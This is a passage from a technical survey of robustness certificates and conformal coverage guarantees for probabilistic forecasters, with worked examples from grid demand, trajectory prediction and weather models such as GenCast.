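Yoon and colleagues also consider a false observation that arrives after the first forecast. The old and new forecasts should agree about the days they both cover, so a second smoothing algorithm adds noise to the newest values instead of the older history. When they appended an exchange rate at a tenth of its true value, the original model's forecasts changed by 16.0% and the smoothed ones by 9.3%. Training with noise reduced the change to 3.4%, and adding smoothing reduced it only to 3.3%. When the new observation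 was correct, smoothing made the forecasts less consistent, increasing the change from 0.3% to 2.4%.

*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2023) extends smoothing to models that forecast many series together, where an attacker can shift the forecast for one series by altering a few others. Yoon and colleagues' theorem also applies to each forecast of such a model if x contains the past values of all the series. η then limits the total change across all the series.

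### Averages that nobody expects

Some smoothing methods average the forecasts instead of mixing their distributions. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) certifies the average output of a model that returns a single number. For a forecaster, such a certificate could cover the mean but not a change in spread. If the standard deviation of a normal forecast doubles from 1 to 2 while the mean stays at 1, the probability of exceeding 4 rises from 0.1% to 6.7%.

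Averaging can also produce a forecast that matches no plausible future. A driver turning left across traffic may go now or wait, but the average of the two paths stops in the middle of the junction. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups the sampled forecasts into clusters, discards outliers and averages only within each cluster. The smoothed forecast is one of these averages, drawn at random with probability proportional to its cluster's size.

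Their certificate concerns a region R made of one box for each chosen cluster:

Pr over the samples [ for all ‖δ‖ ≤ r: Pr over y ∼ g(x + δ) [ y is in R ] ≥ p ] ≥ 1 − β

Here g is the smoothed forecaster. The guarantee covers every perturbation within the radius. The property it certifies includes a probability p, and the guarantee is based on a sample and holds with confidence 1 − β. This is the same kind of specification as the operator's, but it uses randomized smoothing instead of branch and bound. The lower bound p can weaken with each additional cluster, and the boxes must not overlap, which rules out clusters that curve around each other.

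In a test with recorded drives from a simulator, a car crossed the junction only if the forecast gave the other driver more than a 95% chance of waiting. Figueiredo and colleagues counted a decision as risky if the other driver in fact went. Decisions were risky in 2.5% of 200 cases with clustering, 7.5% with plain averaging and 16.5% with an average that discards outliers. Part of the improvement comes from caution, since a forecast that allows for both outcomes reaches 95% less often. In a simulated drone flight past obstacles, the original controller crashed in 36 of 100 runs, the clustered one in 10 and the average without clusters in 41. These results are measured, not guaranteed, and the certificate covers the controller's output at a single step rather than a whole flight.

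*TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certifies forecasts of pedestrians' paths. A noisy copy of the past paths counts as safe if, with 99.9% confidence, at least 99% of the forecasts made from it stay within a chosen distance of the path the pedestrian took. If more than half of the copies are safe, the two-class smoothing formula gives a radius within which the past paths can change while at least half of their noisy copies remain safe. This is weaker than a guarantee that the forecast given to the car is safe.

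The procedure also needs the pedestrian's true future path, so it can assess a model on recorded data but can't certify a forecast as a car makes it. For one pedestrian and a distance of 2 metres, two of the four models reached a radius of 0.73, the most that the noise level and sample size allowed. The other two got no certificate until the distance was 3 metres. A second version of the method requires only the best of 20 forecasts to be close to the truth, which is of limited use in driving because the best forecast can't be identified in advance.

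*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) measures forecast errors but does not compute certificates. On recordings from German roundabouts, an attack that moved a car's past positions by at most 0.25 metres raised the average error of one model, Trajectron++, from 0.12 to 4.99 metres. Averaging the forecasts over 20 copies of the input with noisy positions reduced the error to 1.41 metres. A version that added noise to steering and acceleration, both in training and when forecasting, reduced it to 0.49 metres. But noisy positions made a second model, ADAPT, less accurate under attack, raising its error from 0.66 to 1.58 metres. The theorems hold for any model, but they don't ensure that the smoothed forecasts are accurate.

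### Changes in timing, and constraints on forecasts

The ℓ₂ norm can be a poor measure of change for a time series. If a spike in demand arrives one hour later, the shifted series is far from the original in ℓ₂ although the two look almost the same. Dynamic time warping (DTW) stretches or compresses the series in time so that similar values line up, then measures the remaining differences.

Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, use dynamic time warping (DTW) distance to certify anomaly detectors, which raise an alarm when a score passes a threshold. They replace the score with its median over noisy copies of the input and use the quantile bound to find an ℓ₂ radius r within which the decision can't change. They then convert r into a DTW radius. The intended guarantee is that, with 99.9% confidence, no series within that radius changes the detector's yes-or-no decision;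 it doesn't cover forecast distributions.

The conversion formula gives radii that are too large for some series. For each value, let Δ be its largest difference from the neighbours with which DTW may align it. With M as the largest Δ and R as the ℓ₂ norm of them all, the formula is

DTW radius = √(M² + r² − R²) − M

when r is above R, and zero otherwise. Take 50 values, each 0.1 above the last, and let DTW shift values by one step. For r = 1, the formula gives 0.61. Raising the whole series by 0.15 is a change of 1.06 in ℓ₂, which is outside the certified ball. Its DTW distance is only 0.41, since almost every raised value can line up with the next original value, 0.05 away. A detector that sums the values can therefore change its decision inside the supposedly certified radius. The paper's own argument supports a radius of r − R, which is 0.29 here.

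*GeoCert* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "certified" in another sense. Its certificates mainly concern whether a forecast satisfies stated constraints, such as physical laws. A forecast can obey every physical law and still be badly wrong because someone altered its inputs. The paper's accuracy results are for point forecasts. Its text reports a certification rate of at least 92%, but its results table gives averages of 50% for exchange rates, 59% for solar energy and 69% for weather.

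### False storms in a weather model

The study of GenCast by Imgrund and colleagues shows how much a model's forecasts can change when it has no robustness certificate. GenCast is run repeatedly to produce an ensemble of possible futures. The researchers altered weather data from 2022 for 100 randomly chosen towns and cities and examined the median two-day forecast of five ensemble members.

The abstract describes the attack's size as the share of measurements altered, but the experiments compare it with the natural error in the estimate of the atmosphere's current state. Weather services make this estimate by combining observations with a short forecast. The attack adds noise whose standard deviation is at most 0.25% of the natural error's standard deviation, and the noise can affect values all over the globe.

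| | Average change at the 0.25% limit | Noise needed for a false extreme event |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | +30.7 m/s | About 0.08% |
| Temperature | +24.6°C | About 0.08% |
| Rain in 12 hours | +221 mm | Below 0.05% |

The wind speed is comparable to that of a category 1 hurricane. The attack could also hide real events. It removed Cyclone Amphan's rain from the forecast for the target region and moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans. A statistical test using an exact model of the natural error would have detected about 3% of the attacks on wind and temperature and 0.2% of those on rain. GenCast's randomness did not protect it, because the ensemble shows the range of outcomes the model predicts from its inputs, and all ensemble members start from the same altered data.

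The experiments assume an attacker who knows the model's weights and can alter the combined estimate directly. A real attacker would have to alter it through satellite data and keep up the deception as new forecasts replace old ones.

In April 2025, Imgrund and colleagues wrote that certifiably robust models were not yet available for weather forecasting. None of the certified methods described above covers a global weather model, and the large number of inputs is a serious obstacle for smoothing. GenCast reads two atmospheric states with more than five million values each. Changing every value by 0.25% of its natural error produces an ℓ₂ distance of about eight times the natural error in one value. Smoothing would have to add noise about eight times as large as the natural error to every value even to guarantee that the new median lies between the old 16% and 84% quantiles. That much noise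 would probably ruin the forecast.

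## Guarantees that the actual outcome falls inside the forecast range

A forecast that hardly changes when its inputs change can still be wrong. Suppose demand is Gaussian with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and exceeds capacity on about 16% of days. A forecaster that always outputs μ = 0 is perfectly stable, but it puts the chance of exceeding capacity at 0.003%.

A forecaster can also give correct probabilities and still be sensitive to small input errors. On another grid, the true mean of demand might be 20a, where a is one meter reading. A forecaster that predicts this distribution gives correct probabilities whenever the meter is accurate, but a meter error of 0.1 moves every quantile by 2.

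Robustness depends only on the model, so anyone with the model can study it without knowing the actual demand. A guarantee about the outcome also requires records of past outcomes and an assumption about how they relate to the next one.

A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, demand should exceed capacity on 10% of the days when the forecaster gives that outcome a 10% chance. Coverage is the probability that the actual outcome falls inside the predicted range. If the quantiles at levels 0.05 and 0.95 are calibrated, the range between them has 90% coverage. A forecast can have both properties and still be uninformative. For example, a forecaster can achieve both by ignoring its inputs and predicting the long-run distribution of demand every day.

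### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a forecaster's past errors to build a range with guaranteed coverage. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a simple version, split conformal prediction. With a 90% target and 99 days set aside for calibration, it has four steps:

1. Train the forecaster on other days, then leave it unchanged.
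2. For each of the 99 calibration days, compute the error, which is the distance between the predicted mean and the actual demand.
3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest. (With n errors and a target of 1 − α, the rank is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here that is 0.9 × 100.)
4. For a new day, predict the range from μ minus this error to μ plus this error.

Suppose the 90th smallest error is 1.8. At (0.5, 0.2), where μ is 1.0, the range runs from −0.8 to 2.8. The forecaster's own Gaussian would give −0.645 to 2.645, which is too narrow for its observed errors.

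The proof uses only the rank of the new day's error when it is sorted together with the 99 old ones. If every ordering of the 100 days is equally likely and there are no ties, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The outcome falls inside the range exactly when the rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%.

This argument holds even for a poor forecaster, which makes large errors and so gets a wide range. With nine errors, the rule takes the largest, and with eight or fewer, no finite range can have guaranteed 90% coverage.

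Other measures of error work equally well. For a forecaster that outputs quantiles, a common choice is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the range between the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles, counted as negative if the outcome falls inside the range. The method then moves both ends of each new range outwards by the 90th smallest of these values, or inwards if that value is negative. Because every range is adjusted by the same amount, the forecaster's ranges remain wider on uncertain days.

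### An average over cases

The exact guarantee is

Pr over the 99 calibration days and the next day [ the outcome is in the range ] ≥ 90%

This probability is an average over calibration sets, but the operator has only one. If the days are independent draws from one distribution, about 6% of calibration sets produce ranges with less than 85% coverage. If the operator uses the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th, 97% of calibration sets produce ranges with at least 90% coverage.

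The guarantee is also an average over future days. If heat waves make up 5% of days, the range could miss on every one of them and still have 90% coverage, provided it missed on only about 5% of the other days. No method can fully fix this without assumptions about the distribution. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) recounts a proof that guaranteeing coverage for each individual input without such assumptions requires ranges of infinite expected length. A weaker guarantee is possible for groups of days. The operator could calibrate heat-wave days separately, using at least nine past ones, and get 90% coverage on average over such days.

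### Why time series are harder

Exchangeability is the assumption that every ordering of the data is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it, but demand records usually don't, because hot days come in runs, demand grows over the years, and a forecaster trained on old data goes out of date. Suppose the forecaster's errors during calibration are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the 90% forecast range has a half-width of about 1.645. If new air conditioners then raise demand by 1, coverage falls from 90% to 74%.

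One remedy is to give recent errors more weight. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the loss of coverage by a weighted sum of total variation distances between the old data and the new, so low weights on outdated days keep the loss small. But the operator doesn't know these distances, so the bound justifies the weights without providing a coverage figure the operator can rely on.

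Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the range after every outcome instead. Their method starts with a permitted miss rate of α₁ = 10% and updates it each day:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(0.1 − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the range missed the outcome and 0 otherwise. With their step size of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the permitted miss rate by 0.45 percentage points, which widens later ranges, and a hit raises it by 0.05 points. If the rate falls below zero, the method predicts an infinite range, which always contains the outcome.

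For any sequence of outcomes, this limits the total number of misses to 10% of the days since the start, plus 21. The first year can therefore have up to 57 misses, compared with the 36 or 37 that the target implies. The limit holds even if an attacker alters the readings, as long as the records of actual demand are correct.

The limit applies only to the number of misses, so all 57 could fall on the hottest days of the year. A method that predicts an infinite range on nine of every ten days and an empty range on the tenth also achieves 90% coverage in the long run, but its forecasts are useless.

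Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of 12 stocks and showed results for four where the uncorrected ranges clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the correction, coverage over two-year windows differed from 90% by about as much as chance alone would produce.

Two papers from November 2026 examine what such corrections can guarantee. Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, distinguishes observed misses from each range's true probability of missing the outcome. Fang proves that no method with bounded ranges can keep this probability below a target at every step without assumptions about how the distribution shifts. The method has to choose each range before the outcome arrives, and a sudden shift can put the outcome far outside it.

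Fang's method therefore controls the average of these probabilities:

Pr [ for all times τ: the average probability of a miss up to τ is at most α ] ≥ 1 − δ

Fang's method adds a statistical margin and a buffer to the count of misses before each update. An average miss rate since the start can hide a bad week, so Fang also gives a version for recent periods. That version's ranges stay wider than necessary if the period has a fixed length.

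Strictly limiting the number of misses can make the coverage of individual ranges less accurate when the data are not shifting. Over 10,000 independent days, ranges with exactly 90% coverage would miss about 1,000 times, with a standard deviation of 30. A method that never allows more than 21 extra misses must therefore sometimes widen a range that was already right. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) finds that, over T days, a method can keep the miss rate within a multiple of 1/√T of the target on every sequence and still match the accuracy of split conformal prediction, up to a constant factor, when the data are independent. Any limit that shrinks faster than 1/√T makes the coverage of individual ranges less accurate.

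### A certificate for forecast error under shift

Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift*, try to bound forecast error instead of coverage. They keep a trained forecaster fixed and add a small correction layer with random weights, which they update as outcomes arrive. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, their theorem gives

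error after the shift ≤ training error + complexity + ½ × disagreement + λ

The complexity term allows for chance and grows as the random weights move away from their starting distribution. Its proof allows each observation to depend on earlier ones, as in a time series. The method computes the disagreement term by drawing several versions of the correction layer and measuring how much their forecasts differ from one another on old inputs and on new ones. The last term, λ, measures how much the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

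Nobody can compute λ before the new outcomes arrive, so the certificate used during forecasting omits it. The certificate also uses bounded substitutes for the usual forecast errors. Huang and colleagues use it to restrain the updates and signal a shift, and they state that it doesn't bound the mean absolute error they report. The table gives that error for a convolutional forecaster predicting 24 steps ahead.

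| Training data → test data | Full method | Without the certificate | Without online updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One electricity transformer → another | 0.529 | 0.629 | 2.540 |
| Flu-like illness, 2009–2020 → 2021–2026 | 1.267 | 1.285 | 4.460 |
| Weather in Miami → New York | 0.349 | 0.556 | 0.809 |

Learning from new outcomes accounts for most of the improvement, and the certificate adds a smaller gain. Both gains were measured but are not guaranteed. In the illness data, the pandemic changed how past cases relate to future ones, and the missing λ would measure this kind of change.

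### Coverage when someone alters the readings

Perturbations break exchangeability too. Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *COLEP*, point out that an attack at forecast time changes the new input but not the calibration data, so the usual proof no longer applies. Robust conformal prediction restores the guarantee by combining it with a bound on the model:

Pr over the calibration days and the next day [ for all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: the range computed from x + δ contains the outcome ] ≥ 1 − α

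*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) obtains the bound from a neural network verifier. Suppose the operator receives the readings (0.5, 0.2) and knows that each may be wrong by up to 0.1. The true a then lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the verifier proves that the correct μ lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The calibration error is 1.8, so the robust range runs from 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0 to 1.2 + 1.8 = 3.0. This range contains the one that the true readings would have produced, whatever they are, so its coverage is at least as high.

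This version runs the verifier for every forecast. Another runs it only during calibration and replaces each of the 99 errors with the largest error that any allowed perturbation could cause. New forecasts then need no verification, but the operator must recalibrate if ε changes. For the small forecaster, no error can grow by more than 0.2, so the half-width is at most 2.0.

Jeary and colleagues tested both versions on networks that predict quantiles of the total reward in simulated games. They aimed for 90% coverage, and an attack changed each input by at most ε. The table shows coverage for one game, with the average width of the range in brackets.

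| ε | Standard conformal | Verifier at forecast time | Verifier at calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 87.1% (0.480) | 92.8% (0.605) | 91.0% (0.534) |
| 0.02 | 83.4% (0.484) | 95.1% (0.673) | 92.3% (0.606) |
| 0.04 | 74.5% (0.490) | 98.5% (0.855) | 96.6% (0.806) |

The attack takes a single gradient step, so a stronger one might lower the standard method's coverage further. The robust versions have guaranteed coverage against every attack within the limit, but at ε = 0.04 their ranges are 64% to 74% wider than the standard ones. Their coverage is far above 90%, which suggests that some of this width is unnecessary.

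Randomized smoothing can supply the bound for classifiers, where the prediction is a set of labels instead of a range. The method averages each label's error score, a number between 0 and 1, over noisy copies of the input and applies Φ⁻¹ to the average. A perturbation of ℓ₂ size ε can change the result by at most ε/σ. Subtracting ε/σ from the result before comparing it with the calibrated threshold therefore keeps every label that would be in the set for the clean input.

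The original smoothing method's guarantee was invalid because it ignored the sampling error in the average. Later researchers added a correction, but in Jeary and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 photographs with ε = 0.03, the corrected method returned all ten labels for every image, so its 100% coverage was uninformative. An extra transformation of the scores reduced the average number of labels per image to 8.4, and using the verifier at forecast time gave an average of 4.5. But verification took about 0.5 seconds per image, compared with 0.09 for smoothing, and its bounds become too loose for large networks.

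*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by using networks whose outputs provably can't change by more than the input does. A simple formula then bounds the score, with almost no extra computation even on ImageNet. The paper also bounds how far an attack can lower coverage for users who want to keep the smaller standard sets. These bounds use a separate set of evaluation data and hold for all attack sizes at once, with a chosen confidence.

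*Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction* (2023) requires coverage only under most perturbations, rather than the worst one, in return for smaller prediction sets. In early work on time series, *Guaranteeing Robustness Against Real-World Perturbations in Time Series Classification* (Franco, Spiegelberg and colleagues, 2024) combines smoothing with conformal prediction for a classifier used in cars and reports better resistance to perturbations than standard conformal prediction.

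The robust guarantees of Jeary et al. and Massena et al. still require the calibration data to be exchangeable with the new case as it was before the attack. A verifier can account for a faulty meter, but not for a rise in demand caused by new air conditioners.

### Conformal bounds on the network's own output

"Coverage" can also refer to predictions of a network's output rather than the actual outcome. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, the 2025 study of networks that label every pixel of an image, uses conformal inference to predict what the network will output when random perturbations change the image.

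The method runs the network on about 4,000 randomly perturbed copies of an image and builds a region around the outputs. It then runs the network on 8,000 new copies, measures how far their outputs fall outside the region, and enlarges the region according to the second-largest of these distances. With 99.7% confidence, the enlarged region contains the output for at least 99.9% of perturbations drawn from the same distribution. A pixel counts as robust if its original label scores higher than every other label throughout the region. The method took about 18 minutes on average for a road-scene network with 12.5 million parameters.

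Exchangeability holds here because a computer draws all the perturbations independently from a distribution that the researchers chose. They can also generate as many calibration cases as their computing time allows, while the grid operator has to wait a day for each new outcome. But the guarantee doesn't cover perturbations that an attacker chooses, and it doesn't concern whether any label is correct.

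## Does a probabilistic output call for a probabilistic guarantee?

A forecast such as "a 30% chance of rain" already allows for more than one outcome, so it can seem odd to demand certainty about the model behind it. The argument for giving such models probabilistic guarantees has four premises:

1. The useful properties of a forecast distribution are probabilities, quantiles or averages.
2. "Demand never exceeds capacity" can't hold of a forecast that gives every value some probability.
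3. For many of these models, sampling is the only way to examine the distribution, so a certificate has to come with a confidence level.
4. People who use forecasts already decide by weighing risks, so a guarantee that leaves a small risk suits them.

From these it is supposed to follow that a probabilistic guarantee fits such a model better than a deterministic one.

Berrada and colleagues state the first premise: most real applications involve randomness, which makes formal specifications "inherently probabilistic". Xu, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) state the second in *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training*: the usual definition of certification "does not work when the network's output is stochastic". *GenCtrl* (2026), a toolkit for estimating which outputs a user can steer a generative model towards, states the third: "we rely on statistical guarantees". Lerch (2016) states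 the fourth in *Probabilistic forecasting and comparative model assessment, with focus on extreme events*, calling probabilistic forecasts "essential for informed decision making". In control engineering, *Constraint-Tightening and Stability in Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2015) goes further, saying that allowing a small probability of violation "seems more appropriate in some applications", such as meeting demand in a warehouse.

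### What the claim has to mention

The first premise is mostly true. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* explains that even a single-number forecast needs a stated target, such as the mean or a quantile, or a stated rule for scoring errors. But some useful properties either hold or fail for a given input, such as the requirement that predicted quantiles never cross.

Where the premise is true, it determines only what the property is about. The operator's condition μ + 1.645σ ≤ 4 concerns a quantile, but it is either true or false for each pair of readings. The premise gives no reason to think that the condition may fail for some pairs.

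The second premise is true of a Gaussian, which gives every range of values some probability. Models that produce text or commands can get around it with a fixed check after the random draw. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) recommends such a check, which stops any output that breaks the rule from reaching the user. The same check would make a forecast misleading. If the operator discarded every sampled future with demand above 4, the forecast would never exceed capacity, but the operator would lose the warning that demand still could.

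So the claim about a forecast has to allow for exceedances, and "at most 5%" replaces "never". The 5% limit could still apply to every reading or only to most of them. Xu and colleagues reject the usual definition and choose "every". They require that, for all inputs in a region, the error stays below a threshold with probability at least 1 − δ. Researchers who certify forecasters make the same choice. Yoon and colleagues define robustness by the worst perturbation within a limit, and Zhang and colleagues, in *GeoCert*, call a forecaster certified only if it satisfies its constraints under all perturbations within a bound.

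### Whether sampling is unavoidable

A network that outputs a mean and a spread is a plain counterexample to any general form of the third premise, since a formula turns those two numbers into an exceedance probability. Xu and colleagues show that a proof is possible even when the network draws random numbers internally. They work with variational autoencoders, which have two parts. An encoder maps the input to a Gaussian over a few hidden values, and a decoder turns a random draw of those values into the output. The proof has three steps:

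1. Bound the means and spreads that the encoder can produce over the whole input region.
2. Find a box that contains the random draw with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever of those Gaussians it comes from.
3. Bound the decoder's error over the box, as for any network without randomness.

Suppose a draw from the small forecaster's Gaussian were such a hidden value, with a mean anywhere from 0 to 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The box from −1.65 to 3.65 contains the draw at least 95% of the time for every mean in that range. If bound propagation shows that the decoder never turns a value in this box into a demand above 4, the 5% limit holds for every reading, without sampling or a confidence level. Xu and colleagues use such bounds during training to make networks easier to certify.

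A diffusion model is also a fixed function of its input and its random noise, so in principle the same proof could cover it, but the amount of noise makes this difficult. To contain 1,000 independent Gaussian values with 95% probability, a box must extend about four standard deviations either side of the mean in every dimension. The verifier would have to propagate that box through every denoising step, and the resulting bounds would almost certainly be useless.

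Autoregressive models become intractable for a different reason, which is that the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of steps. Some forecasters, which *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) treats as a separate category, divide the possible outcomes into bins and output a probability for each bin. For one step ahead, the probability of exceeding capacity is the sum of the probabilities of the bins above capacity. But with 100 bins and 24 hourly steps, there are 10^48 possible paths. A search like BEAVER, which follows the most likely continuations first, works well only if a few paths account for most of the probability, and that is unlikely when demand is spread over many bins.

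The third premise therefore holds for diffusion models and long autoregressive forecasts, at least with present methods. But the reasons have little to do with randomness in the output. *GenCtrl* cites the fact that generative models are nonlinear, have many dimensions and follow unknown dynamics. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) points out that a language model becomes deterministic when the user sets its temperature to zero, since temperature controls the randomness of its choices. The model is still a black box, and its answers are no more certain to be correct. Marzari and colleagues resorted to sampling for ordinary image classifiers because exact verification was inconclusive on the hard cases.

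The available guarantee also depends on access to the model. A customer who can only send queries to a forecaster can't run a verifier on its weights. If each reply contains an exact mean and standard deviation, it gives the exact exceedance probability for that input, but a claim about all inputs has to rest on something else, such as smoothing or a limit on how fast the output can change.

### Weighing risks when someone may alter the readings

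The fourth premise describes forecast users well. Besher and colleagues list hospital planners, power-system operators and flood forecasters among those who need more than a single predicted value. For example, if reserve power costs a grid operator 1 unit a day and a shortage without it costs 100, buying the reserve is worthwhile whenever the probability that demand will exceed capacity is above 1%.

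At the readings (0.9, 0), that probability is 1.39%, so the operator should buy. An attacker who lowers the first reading to 0.8 reduces the forecast to 0.82%. The operator then weighs the risks correctly, buys nothing and faces an expected loss of 1.39 instead of a cost of 1. The operator can't detect the mistake by weighing risks, because the calculation takes the forecast probability as given.

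The operator could instead buy whenever some pair of readings within 0.1 of the received pair gives a probability above 1%. This rule defeats the attack, but on a day when the reading of 0.8 is genuine, the operator pays 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.82. If the operator knew what share of such readings were false in this way, it could average over the two cases, and the precaution would be worthwhile above a share of about 32%. But an attacker can change that share at will, so the operator has no stable figure to use. The operator therefore needs to take the worst case over inputs while still using probabilities for outcomes.

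The premise does more for the use of samples. Suppose a test certifies the 5% limit for one pair of readings with α = 0.1%, and consider a demand drawn from the forecast:

- If the true exceedance probability is at most 5%, the draw exceeds capacity at most 5% of the time.
- If it is above 5%, the test issues a certificate at most 0.1% of the time, so the chance of a certificate followed by an exceedance is at most 0.1%.

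In both cases, the chance of being told that the limit holds and then seeing an exceedance is at most 5%, the same as with a proof. Someone who accepts a 5% risk therefore loses almost nothing by also accepting a 0.1% chance of a false certificate.

The two risks are spread differently over time, though. With a limit of 5%, exceedances come on separate days, at most about 18 a year on average. A false certificate stays false until somebody repeats the test. If the true probability were 30%, the operator would see about 110 exceedances a year while holding a certificate that looked valid. The expected number of exceedances, averaged over all possible tests, is still small, but a user who could not survive one such year has reason to prefer a proof.

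### The version that survives

The argument supports a narrower conclusion than the one it started with:

*If a model's output is a distribution, its specification should usually limit a probability, quantile or average of that distribution. The limit should hold for every input that a fault or an attacker could produce. A proof should back it where a verifier can bound the quantity, and samples with a stated confidence level where none can.*

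Only the first sentence depends on the output being a distribution. The second depends on who or what can change the inputs, and the third on the model's size and the verifier's access to it. An operator who trusts the readings and knows their distribution can reasonably ask for a limit that holds for 99% of them. Someone using a classifier can reasonably do the same under those conditions, so this choice is not evidence of a special link between probabilistic models and probabilistic guarantees.

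Applied to three kinds of forecaster, the narrower conclusion gives three different certificates:

| What the forecaster outputs | Best guarantee for the 5% limit | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| A mean and standard deviation | Proof for every reading in the set | Verification time, and a fixed shape that may be wrong in the tail |
| Quantiles, including level 0.95 | Proof for every reading in the set | Verification time, and no detail between or beyond the chosen levels |
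| Samples only | 99% confidence for every perturbation within a radius of one input | Thousands of runs per forecast, and a smoothed model in place of the original |

### A Gaussian output

For a forecaster that outputs μ and σ, branch and bound can prove that μ + 1.645σ ≤ 4 over the whole input set. That one proof covers every later forecast from readings in the set. The network has to be small or simple enough for the verifier. Even the winner of the 2026 verification competition often failed on tiny vision transformers, so verifying a large forecasting transformer is probably infeasible.

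The choice of output distribution can affect calibration as well as computing time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested this on forecasting foundation models, which are large models trained once on many series and then applied to new series without retraining. The study kept each model's internal network and trained several output layers on it: a Gaussian, a Student's t distribution, a mixture of four distribution families and a set of quantiles. The Gaussian, which is the easiest of these to verify, had significantly worse calibration than the others.

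How much this error matters depends on the limit. Suppose the forecast is Gaussian but the real distribution is a Student's t with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The probability of landing more than two standard deviations above the mean is 2.3% under the forecast and 2.0% in reality, so the 5% limit proved for the forecast also holds for the real risk. At four standard deviations, the probability is 0.003% under the forecast and 0.31% in reality. A proof that the forecast risk never exceeds 0.01% could be correct while the real risk was about 30 times that limit.

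A designer can choose a heavier-tailed family, such as the Student's t distribution that the foundation model Lag-Llama outputs. If the degrees of freedom are held fixed, each quantile is still a location plus a constant times a scale, so the verifier's task hardly changes. Mixtures fit more shapes, but their quantiles have no such formula, and mixtures can be hard to train. *Toto 2.0* (2026) reports that the mixture used in the model's first version became numerically unstable as developers scaled up the model.

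### Quantile outputs

*Toto 2.0* replaced the mixture with nine quantiles, at levels 0.1 to 0.9, and describes quantile outputs as standard among the leading forecasting foundation models. A quantile is an ordinary network output, so a verifier can bound it directly. However, the model sorts its nine outputs before returning them, to prevent quantile crossing. The returned 0.9 quantile is therefore the largest of the nine, and it stays below capacity exactly when all nine outputs do, which takes nine ordinary proofs. The returned median is the fifth smallest, so it stays below a limit when at least five of the nine outputs do. This is harder to verify because the five can differ from one input to the next.

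With these levels, the operator can prove at best that the exceedance probability is at most 10%. Proving the 5% limit requires the 0.95 quantile, which the model doesn't output. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) warn in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that extrapolating beyond the trained levels is unreliable. Other models output more extreme quantiles. *Chronos-2* (2026) compares its model's calibration with that of other such models, and reports that its model did best in 23 of 24 comparisons.

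*Aurora-X* (2026) describes a model that accepts any quantile level as an extra input. A verifier could treat the level like any other input and prove a bound for a range of levels at once. It would also have to check that the predicted quantiles are in the right order, because training does not explicitly prevent them from crossing.

All of these proofs concern the forecast. For the actual outcome, the best guarantee is the robust conformal range of Jeary and colleagues, which keeps its coverage under attack as long as the days are exchangeable. Across three simulated games, at the largest perturbation they tested, the robust ranges were 22% to 74% wider than the standard ones. Verification time also grows quickly with network size. It was 0.5 seconds per image for their smaller classifier and 7.2 seconds for a larger one, while smoothing took the same time for both.

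For networks too large to verify, *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) presents a method that needs only one noisy copy of each input. Coverage is then an average over the noise as well as the data. The noise must be drawn anew each time, because an attacker who knows it in advance can break the guarantee.

### Samples only

If a forecaster only produces samples of possible futures, the operator can smooth it and certify the exceedance probability with a binomial interval. In the earlier example, this took 10,000 runs for one pair of readings, and the next forecast would need another 10,000. A quantile forecaster, such as the one in *Aurora-X*, runs its main network only once to get all the quantiles it needs.

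A loose statistical bound can waste many of these runs. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems to regulators, uses Hoeffding's inequality and concedes that the result may drastically overstate the failure rate. With 4,603 samples and no failures, the inequality gives an upper limit of 2.2% on the failure rate at 99% confidence, while the zero-failure rule gives 0.1%.

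A sampler can also support a guarantee about real outcomes. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* (2026) uses a diffusion model to predict where a system's state will be at each of K time steps, then calibrates the predicted regions on recorded trajectories. The guarantee is

Pr over the calibration data [ for every time step: Pr [ the state is outside its region ] ≤ α ] ≥ 1 − δ

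Here α is the permitted risk and δ is the chance that the calibration data are misleading. Covering every time step at once takes relatively few extra trajectories. With regions fixed in advance, a 5% risk and 99% confidence, the zero-failure rule needs 90 failure-free trajectories for one hour and 152 for all 24 hours of a day. The guarantee assumes that the starting states and disturbances come from fixed distributions, so it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses them.

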